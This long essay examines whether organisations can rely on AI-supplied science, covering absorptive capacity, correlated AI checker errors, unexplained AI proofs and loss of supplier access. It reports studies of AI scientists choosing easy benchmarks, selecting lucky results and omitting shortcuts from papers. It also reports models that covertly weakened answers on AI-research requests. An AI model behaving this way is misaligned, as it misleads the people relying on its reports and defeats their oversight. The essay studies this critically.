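Economists usually thought of research as a way to produce new information. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms also do research so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In their model, a firm's knowledge is

z = M + γ(θΣM′ + T)

Here M is the firm's own research and ΣM′ is all the research that other firms do. A share θ of that research leaks out, and T is public science, so the bracket contains all the outside knowledge the firm could learn from. The firm takes in only a share γ of this knowledge. That share is its absorptive capacity, and it rises with M.

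Suppose there are 1,000 units of outside knowledge about hospital infections, most of them from AI systems. The council does 20 units of research itself (M) and can absorb 30 percent of the outside knowledge (γ), so it has 20 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 320 units of knowledge. To save money, it cuts its own research to 5 units, and the share it can absorb falls to 5 percent, which leaves it with 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 55 units. Its accounts would show a loss of 15 units of research, but it has lost 265 units of knowledge. These numbers are invented, but any organisation that does only a small part of the world's research has more to lose from a fall in γ than from the fall in M that causes it.

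Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain why γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, depends on M, the firm's own spending on research. People learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. In one experiment the paper cites, students who knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is complex, builds on earlier findings, advances quickly or is hard to put into writing. It matters less when a supplier, such as a contract laboratory, tailors the knowledge to the firm's needs. A superintelligent supplier could do the same for the council, which would help, but its research would probably also be very complex and arrive very fast.

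Cohen and Levinthal tested their model with data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the 1970s. Firms tended to spend more of their revenue on research where progress depended on basic sciences such as physics, whose findings are harder to apply, than where it depended on applied sciences. This fits the idea that firms did research partly to learn, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured how much they absorbed.

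### Hiring experts when the need arises

The council could try to save money by employing hardly any researchers and hiring experts whenever it had something to judge. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that this works well. A consultant may know the science but not the council's wards, records and past failures, and new technical staff take a long time to become useful. A few brilliant experts aren't enough either, because their colleagues have to know enough to understand them. The council might also hire the wrong people, because sellers of information usually know more about it than buyers do and can take advantage of a buyer who can't tell what it is worth.

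Starting research again also gets harder. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "lockout" for a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field and can never again use new knowledge in it, however valuable. The firm misses signs that the field has become important, and by the time it notices, catching up costs more. When calculators went from electromechanical to electronic, several manufacturers left the business. A firm needs some absorptive capacity even to recognize its value.

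*Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, by Aghion and Jaravel, argues that the same thing can happen to countries. A country far behind the leaders can in principle grow quickly by copying them, but the further behind it is, the more skilled people it may need to copy anything. If it has very few, new discoveries abroad may not give its firms a reason to train more. Aghion and Jaravel conclude that without government investment in education and research, some countries may never catch up. The small country without virologists could therefore fall further behind as AI produces more knowledge, unless AI also makes that knowledge easier to use.

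### Firms that contract out research

Firms have contracted out research for more than a century, and their experience supports part of this argument. *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition* (Grimpe and Kaiser, 2010) studied nearly 4,000 German firms using surveys from 2001, 2005 and 2009. Firms that spent more on outside research made a larger share of their sales from products new to the market, but each extra euro added less, and beyond a certain point the estimated effect of extra spending became negative. Firms that did more research themselves also gained more from outside research.

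The harm from excessive outsourcing is mostly a projection because, as Grimpe and Kaiser acknowledge, firms rarely spend enough on outside research to reach the point where success peaks. For a firm with no research of its own, that point is 87 percent of sales. Firms that contracted out any research spent an average of 2 percent of sales on it, and only about one in a hundred spent more than 38 percent. The benefit of combining inside and outside research has better support and matters more to the council. Even so, most of the firms appear in the data only once, and well-run firms may simply do more of both.

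Reitzig and Wagner (2010) found clearer harm from outsourcing patent filing. The more of this work firms outsourced, the worse they did in patent lawsuits, partly because they forgot what they had once known. Someone who drafts a patent learns where it is weak, and the firm may not need that knowledge until a rival attacks the patent years later. Firms could avoid part of the loss by continuing to file some patents themselves. The council could likewise keep doing a few studies of each kind that it buys.

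But Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd warn in *Overcoming the false dichotomy between internal R&D and external knowledge acquisition* that more in-house research can also limit how much outside knowledge a firm absorbs. Scientists sometimes dismiss a good result because it came from somewhere else, which managers call "not invented here" syndrome. The council's microbiologists might well treat an AI system this way if they thought it threatened their jobs.

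### An AI system that explains its results

AI could make the buyer's own research much less important by making outside knowledge easier to absorb. The supplier's system could explain a finding at whatever level the reader needed, turn it into instructions for a particular hospital ward and answer questions about it at any hour.

| The council | Own research (M) | Share absorbed (γ) | Knowledge (z) |
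|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 20 | 0.30 | 320 |
| After the cuts | 5 | 0.05 | 55 |
| After the cuts, with AI explanations | 5 | 0.40 | 405 |

If AI explanations raised γ to 0.4, the council would know more than it did before the cuts. Cohen and Levinthal allow for something similar when they say that a firm's own research would have no effect on its absorptive capacity if the firm could absorb outside knowledge without any special expertise. Explanations can also make people more expert, as they may have done for a few programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

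This probably already helps small hospitals that do no research. But AI helps mainly with understanding and using outside knowledge. It is less reliable when the council uses it to judge the value of the AI's own results, because a system that is wrong about a result will probably repeat the mistake in its explanation, and a good explanation makes the mistake more convincing. Some correct results may also have no explanation that people can follow.

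The formula has no term for false knowledge. If 10 percent of the 400 units that the council absorbs are false, and nobody there can tell which, its hospitals will act on 40 false units. They might still be better off than with only 55 units if most of the errors do little harm, but not if one of them is the dose of a dangerous drug. The council therefore needs some way to find the errors, and the obvious one is to ask another AI system.

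### Checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose that two AI systems check the supplier's results, and each misses 10 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If their misses are correlated, both miss more:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the two systems together miss 55 out of 1,000 errors, or 5.5 percent, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The result would be the same if the second system repeated the first one's verdict half the time and judged independently the other half. More systems of the same kind might hardly help. If they all repeat the same verdict half the time, any number of them will still miss at least 5 percent.

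| Second checker | Errors it misses alone | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the first AI system | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| An AI system whose misses correlate with the first at 0.5 | 10 percent | 5.5 percent |
| A scientist whose misses are independent | 30 percent | 3 percent |
| An AI system whose misses are independent | 10 percent | 1 percent |

The scientist in the table misses three times as many errors as the second AI system but is still more useful than an AI system with a correlation of 0.5. The council could therefore have good reason to employ people who are worse than AI at finding mistakes. But their independence is easy to lose. A scientist who reads the AI's explanation before looking at the data, or who learned the subject from the same AI, will tend to miss the same errors.

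Jeannot thinks shared blind spots are a serious danger when AI systems propose a hypothesis, test it and validate the result. If the systems all come from the same models and training data, a system that repeats another's work produces only "an echo". Jeannot has no measurements, but in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models on simpler tasks. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. A second supplier may therefore protect the council less than it expects, although checking research is very different from answering test questions.

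People share blind spots too, as they did for decades about the cause of stomach ulcers. An experiment is often a better check than the judgment of either people or AI, because whether bacteria survive a drug doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. But it is a weaker check if the system that made the prediction also decides which data to use and which results to report.

### What a finished paper leaves out

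In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI scientists that can take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper without human help. They asked each system to develop a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts some rows of coloured shapes and rejects others. They invented this puzzle so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

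First, they tested whether the systems would choose easy tests for their methods. Each could pick four of 20 datasets, which ranged from very easy to very hard. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, and 18 percent when it couldn't.

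They also checked whether the systems cheated by looking at the test answers. They deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 percent of the answers, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent three times. It had used a small part of the data or made up its own dataset, rather than looking at the answers, and it didn't always mention this in the finished papers.

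When the systems could choose between two equally good ways to measure success, their choice often depended on the order in which the instructions listed the two. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked whichever measure made their results look better.

The systems did worse at selecting results. Each system runs several studies and chooses which to take further. It should do this without considering scores on the final test, because otherwise it may report whichever study got lucky. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five studies and reversed the final scores, so that the study with the worst results in development had the best final score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that study 49 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 percent.

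A reader of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to detect the four kinds of fault in a collection of projects, half of which had the fault being tested for. With only the paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, catching 78 percent of the faults but wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound projects. At those rates, if 50 of the council's 1,000 studies had such faults, the model would flag about 39 of them along with 285 sound ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

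Both systems were from 2025 and limited to machine learning, and the researchers planted some of the faults the auditor had to find. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes, and newer auditors could find more in the logs. But even a perfect auditor with only the paper can't recover what its writer left out. The council would need the logs, which a supplier might regard as a trade secret, and people who could understand them.

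### Questions that nobody asked

Some answers are easy to check. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language called Lean, and a computer then confirms every step. The council could accept such a proof without trusting the system. Google DeepMind points out that most sciences have nothing comparable, because ideas have to pass slow and costly tests in the real world. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead its work on Co-Scientist, warns that one made-up claim on page 10 of a report can make the whole report worthless. It may take a scientist with deep expertise to catch it.

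Omissions are harder to detect than made-up claims, which at least appear on the page. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving, and a list of 900 ideas about hospital infections doesn't show which ideas the system left out. Jeannot notes that penicillin was not in any roadmap, and a research agenda without it would have looked sensible. Suppose the supplier's owner also sells the stomach medicine that makes patients prone to infection, and the system never suggests studying it. Every study the council buys could be flawless and still miss the medicine's role.

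The council can look for omissions in the system's list only by comparing it with a list from another source. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose ten of the council's scientists, working without AI, list 50 questions they think are worth testing, and 30 of them are also among the system's 900. This suggests that the system finds about 60 percent of the questions such scientists consider worth testing. The scientists can then ask why the system left out the other 20, which will include some bad ideas but may also include the stomach medicine.

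This comparison works only if the scientists think independently of the system. If they have spent years reading its proposals, they may come up with mostly the same questions. The overlap could then rise to 48 out of 50, making the system's list look almost complete. A second AI system could write the other list, but it might leave out the same things. The comparison also can't reveal questions missing from both lists. Still, a council with no researchers couldn't make even this comparison without relying on another outsider.

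### Nuclear sites and hurricane forecasts

Nuclear operators have long had to judge dangerous work that contractors do for them. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland. Regulators then audited the site and concluded that reorganisation had badly weakened the management and technical staff of its operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and had made the authority too dependent on contractors.

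The Office for Nuclear Regulation now expects the operator of every British nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", which includes knowing when it needs outside work and reviewing that work before accepting it. The site licence also requires the operator to keep enough staff to run the site safely, and to assess any organisational change that could affect safety before making it. The operator remains responsible for safety whoever does the work.

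Under a similar rule, the council would have to show that it could still judge the AI's research before it cut its own staff. To keep that ability, it would need to do some research itself, even though the nuclear duty doesn't require operators to do all their own work. Engineers at a nuclear site learn from working on the plant every day, but the council's staff would have nothing similar to learn from if it bought all its research. Research is also harder to specify than a repair, because nobody knows in advance what the right result looks like.

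The US National Hurricane Center is closer to the council's situation because it works with an AI system that is better than its own staff at part of their job. It began working with Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025. Its forecasters compare the model's predictions with those of other models, including some that simulate atmospheric physics, and with measurements from aircraft that fly into the storms. They then write the official forecast themselves.

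In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts did. If the forecasters are making good predictions worse, some people may evacuate unnecessarily and others may stay when they should leave. Perhaps the center should follow the model more closely on paths.

But the center can find this out because its staff still make their own forecasts and compare every forecast with what the storm did. They get the answer within days for every storm. If the council turned down a study of ventilation, it might never find out what the study would have shown.

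## Correct results that no person understands

The health research council needs people who can do research partly because the supplier's AI system might be wrong or leave something out. Suppose that neither ever happens. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that correctly answers every request, whether for a vaccine, a proof or the shape of a protein, but doesn't explain why its answers are correct. They think most people would use the answers, and should. But nobody could say why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle became unavailable.

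### What the oracle leaves out

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. People comprehend a finding if they can explain it, including its assumptions and limits. They can assess it critically if they can challenge it and, when necessary, reject it. They retain capability if they could continue such work without relying entirely on one AI system. No one person needs all three abilities for every finding, as long as scientists collectively have them and new people keep acquiring them.

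Suppose the oracle gives the council a drug for a hospital infection, and the drug passes its trial. The council then knows that the drug works but does not yet understand how. Even if an AI system writes a clear account of how it works that the council's microbiologists can follow, they may still be unable to find a flaw in the account or design the next drug. Heidari and Mohseni expect people who rely heavily on AI to lose these two abilities more easily than the ability to follow an explanation.

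The ability to challenge a finding is useful even if the oracle is never wrong, because a correct answer doesn't help much if people asked the wrong question. Suppose the council asked for a drug that clears the infection within 30 days and does no harm in that time. The oracle's drug does both, but it works by blocking an enzyme that growing bones also need. A pharmacologist who knew this would worry about children, while someone who knew only the trial results would have no reason to. A more helpful system would mention the danger without being asked, so how much people lose depends partly on what the system tells them unprompted.

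### How the unexplained share grows

If AI produces verified findings faster than people can understand them, the share they understand falls. Suppose scientists in some field can understand 100 findings a year, and the field produces 100 in the first year and twice as many each year after that.

| Year | New findings | Total so far | Understood so far | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |
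| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 67 percent |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 300 | 43 percent |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 400 | 27 percent |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 500 | 16 percent |

After n years the share is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which comes to about 1 percent after ten years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people never get faster. If AI explanations let them understand 50 percent more findings each year than the year before, the share they understand after five years would be 43 percent instead of 16. If their capacity doubled every year too, there would be no gap.

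The share also gives all findings equal weight. Scientists would presumably start with the ones that matter most, so the 500 they understand might include nearly everything doctors use. But findings build on one another. If a new treatment rests on three earlier findings, and each independently has a 16 percent chance of being understood, the chance that people understand all three is 0.4 percent.

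Whether the gap is bad depends on what counts as scientific progress. The philosopher Alexander Bird thinks science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which would make all 3,100 findings progress. Finnur Dellsén, also a philosopher, thinks it progresses when people can correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni follow Dellsén and would count the 2,600 unexplained findings as potential progress, though they are happy for people to use them in the meantime.

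### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

The gap between confirming a result and understanding it is easiest to see in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof in Lean even if no person has followed the argument. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved, and 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

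According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a month to understand each result, all 372 would take 31 years of work. Many specialists could share that work, but they would have to put off their own research.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the primes never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect on average.

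A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run several independent checking programs on it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

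Alpöge released no paper that explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge was joking when he first said it ran to more than 250,000. Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about 12 years.

The certificate is already useful, because mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. But nearly all mathematicians were already convinced that the hypothesis was true, and they wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that people valued such problems because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection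 between distant areas. If the proof contains such an idea, nobody has yet identified it.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and it became public on the same day as Alpöge's. By contrast, mathematicians can read Masullo's proof but are still working out whether it is correct.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how hard certain quantities are to calculate. For a grid of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. They look almost the same, and both extend to larger grids. Computers can calculate the determinant of a huge grid quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications could do the same for the permanent. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine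 in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n grid requires at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could be far higher than either bound.

These proofs are much easier to approach than Alpöge's. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof as a 70-page paper, with Claude as its only author, plus 73,000 lines of Lean. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, noted three days after the release that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand. But specialists can read 70 pages, and Tom Gur of Cambridge had already judged that the work goes far beyond earlier techniques. People may well understand this proof within a few months, but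 it is harder to predict whether they will ever understand Alpöge's.

### What mathematicians fear losing

The Riemann proof came during a debate about whether such results help mathematics. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in the subject. They accept that AI can solve major problems. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) sets out their objection. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. Solved problems were therefore a good proxy for understanding. AI companies now aim directly at solving the problems, and can produce solutions much faster than anyone can discuss them and simplify them for students.

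The medallists also say the companies have rushed out some solutions before anyone could write them up properly, identify the new methods or credit earlier work. They think even a truly original idea from an AI system won't be fruitful unless people develop it and connect it to the rest of mathematics.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) made a similar argument in June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It says that a proof should show why its conclusion is true as well as making it certain, and warns that automation may permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. It also says that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Anyone can download Alpöge's proof, but if asking Claude is the only practical way to make sense of its 17 million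 lines of code, mathematicians still need a proprietary system to understand it.

These ideas are older than AI proofs. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He had learned this partly from his own mistakes. In the 1970s he proved many major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He recalled in a 1994 essay that other mathematicians soon began to leave the field, and that some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good problems remained, but his papers had not conveyed how he thought about them. He later put much more effort into helping others understand his methods, and proved fewer theorems. OpenAI's October release could similarly discourage students from entering many fields at once.

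In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Some mathematicians doubted that this was a proof, because no person could go through every case. Heidari and Mohseni think that mathematicians eventually accepted it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI may produce a proof without any strategy that a person understands.

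Not everyone shares the medallists' worry, and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained publicly why he had not signed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. People proved it over decades in thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. AI has since made that proof more secure. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math has translated it into Lean and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

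Nguyen's example is a good objection to the view that one person must understand a whole proof, but a weaker one to Heidari and Mohseni, who only require that the understanding exist somewhere in the community. Different specialists understood different parts of the classification. Some of them have spent decades writing a shorter and more complete version, partly because they feared that the knowledge would be lost when their generation died.

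### Whether an AI system is just another expert

Scientists accept most of what they know on trust. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. If each had insisted on checking everything, they could never have done the experiment.

In "Of Opaque Oracles" (2025), Ortmann argues that dependence on AI raises no new problem of this kind. People can reasonably rely on an AI system once they have established that it is reliable, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Most patients rely on their doctors in much the same way.

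Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a physicist trusts a colleague, somebody still understands the result. Others can question that person, dispute the answer and hold them responsible for it. When no one understands an AI system's result, there is nobody to ask. They add that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding, which people can't get by trusting someone else.

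This reply is partly open to doubt, because people can question an AI system too, and today's models often answer more patiently than a busy professor. Scientists and AI systems differ more clearly in responsibility. A scientist who misleads colleagues can lose a reputation or a job, whereas at present only the AI system's developer can face consequences. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists might one day accept AI systems as members of their community. But if only the AI systems understood the world, people would still be unable to explain or dispute claims about it from their own understanding.

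Reliability is also harder to establish than it sounds. Suppose the council checks 1,000 of the system's predictions about antibiotics, and all of them are right. The council can then be about 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar predictions is below 0.3 percent, but it learns much less about the system's predictions on dementia. Yet a superintelligent system would probably be most valuable where people know least and have the fewest results to compare with its answers.

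Another objection to Heidari and Mohseni is that scientists have always lost understanding. Few physicists could derive all the theory their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni answer that toolmakers and other specialists still understood what most scientists had forgotten. Earlier tools also took over particular steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can take over the judging too.

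Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would matter less whether people understood an AI system's results well enough to catch mistakes if they could independently confirm that the system was always right and aligned with what they wanted. But they think understanding would still matter, both because it is valuable in itself and because a society can't really decide its own future if it can't understand or contest the knowledge it acts on. Many people would share these values, but not everyone would give up much for them, and the council's patients might care very little whether anyone could explain their cure.

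### Control without understanding

James Evans and Eamon Duede observe in "After Science" (2025) that AI may let people control nature faster than they come to understand it. Medicine has often been in this position. Surgeons used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without one. The helpful dose of lithium is close to the poisonous one, but doctors manage the risk by measuring the level in a patient's blood. Careful testing can therefore provide much of the assurance that an explanation would.

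Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors prescribe such a medicine once it has passed its trials, provided that its record makes clear that nobody understands it yet and other scientists keep looking for the explanation. The council could then use an effective drug to save patients while its microbiologists worked out why it was effective.

An explanation can still be useful when it comes long after the result. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. His finding helped researchers understand why small doses prevent blood clots, and many people now take aspirin to prevent a second heart attack.

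The history of scurvy shows what can go wrong when people use a remedy without knowing why it works. In 1795 the Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors, and the disease nearly disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many people thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less of the vitamin. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors got fresh food more often. Then scurvy broke out badly on a British Arctic expedition in 1875, even though it carried plenty of lime juice.

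The navy had a verified finding about lemons, but without an explanation it could not tell that the finding did not apply to limes. An oracle would have given the right answer, but only if someone had first suspected that the choice of fruit mattered and asked.

AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a modern example. *The Death Of The Scientist* (Walker, 2025) points out that AlphaFold doesn't explain the physics of folding or the steps by which a protein folds. It works well for proteins made of the roughly 20 amino acids common in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of others. To predict the shapes of proteins made from those, AlphaFold would need more data, which don't exist. A good theory of folding might apply to those proteins too. A superintelligent system might find such a theory, and people could then try to learn it.

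### Learning from the machine

There is some evidence that people can learn what an AI system has discovered. Lisa Schut and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any person. AlphaZero stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers rather than words. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept the patterns that differed from those they found in human games and that another program could learn from examples.

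Then they turned these concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters. The players first solved some puzzles without help. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on these than on the first set.

This is encouraging, but the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that just practised. The researchers had also discarded concepts that the other program couldn't learn, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The pupils were among the best chess players in the world, and the council could learn from its AI system in this way only if it still had some excellent microbiologists for the system to teach.

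Mathematicians have already had one similar success. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that specialists had begun to make sense of it. They had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and another of the specialists, Maksym Radziwiłł, had developed some of the techniques it used. People had already done much of the intellectual work, which must have made the proof's ideas easier to recognise.

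People can also build on AI results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May one of the company's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that the disproof has already inspired further work.

The length of Alpöge's proof may be a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. People have understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet when Anthropic used AI to translate it into Lean in September, the result ran to some 13 million lines. A Lean proof includes steps that a mathematician would skip. Landymore reports that Alpöge bets most of his proof is unnecessary. A patient group of specialists, perhaps with Claude's help, might reduce it to something a graduate student could learn.

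This may not always work. Logicians have shown that some short, provable statements have no proof that anyone could read in a lifetime, though nobody knows how many of these statements people care about. The more immediate problem is that explaining a result takes time, and someone has to pay for it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. But Leech and colleagues found that only ten of its October proofs came with the prompts the company had used and a summary of the model's attempts. Specialists have to reconstruct the reasoning behind the others.

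### Scientists as interpreters

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", which *Nature* published in 2000, describes a world where ordinary scientists never catch up with the discoveries they are trying to understand. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, people with greatly enhanced minds, now make all the important discoveries. They share their findings directly from brain to brain, and ordinary scientists can read only translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant of them. Some scientists have given up, and others spend their careers interpreting what the metahumans have written and built.

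Mathematicians who study Alpöge's code are doing something similar, though the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that they have a better chance of success. Unlike researchers in most fields, they can also be certain that the result they are trying to explain is correct. A biologist who couldn't make sense of an AI system's finding might wonder whether it was wrong.

Chiang's editors think the interpreters' work is worth doing. The metahumans are so different from ordinary people that they may overlook uses for their discoveries that people badly need. The editors hope, for example, for a treatment that would let adults gradually improve their own minds, which the metahumans have no reason to develop. An AI system that understood people's needs would overlook fewer of these uses. But if its discoveries were as hard to follow as the metahumans', people would still need interpreters to tell them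 what they could ask for.

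## Loss of access to the supplier

Anyone who orders discoveries from an AI system, or tries to interpret them, needs access to the system. A customer of science as a service can lose that access if a government orders the supplier to stop. The supplier can also refuse some kinds of work, raise its price or retire the model that the customer relies on, and the service can break down. The harm depends on how long the customer has to wait and what it can still do for itself in the meantime.

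### Refusals, prices, retirements and failures

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with a limit on help with building the most advanced language models. The models would detect such requests and give less effective answers without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, said the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limit visible, but kept it (The Next Web, 2026).

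A hidden limit is worse for a buyer of research than an open refusal. If the health research council's supplier refused to study a certain drug, the council could look for another supplier. But if the supplier quietly provided weak ideas about the drug, the council might decide the drug wasn't worth studying. Only people who knew the subject well would be likely to notice.

Prices have recently fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. But competition protects only customers who can switch suppliers or do the work themselves. If the council could do the same research itself for $50 million a year, no supplier could charge it much more than that for long. If it needed ten years to rebuild its laboratories and had no other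 supplier, it might have to pay several times as much.

Suppliers also retire old models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that writes code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that nobody could reproduce those papers' results without it. After protests, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers who applied.

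A technical failure can destroy work as well as delay it. In December 2021 a faulty backup program from Hewlett Packard Enterprise deleted about 77 terabytes of research data from Kyoto University's supercomputer. Fourteen research groups lost files, and four of them couldn't recover theirs from backups. The council would face a similar risk if the only records of its studies were on the supplier's computers.

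### The June 2026 cut-off

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small number of partners use it, to defend software against attack.

On June 12, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed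 available.

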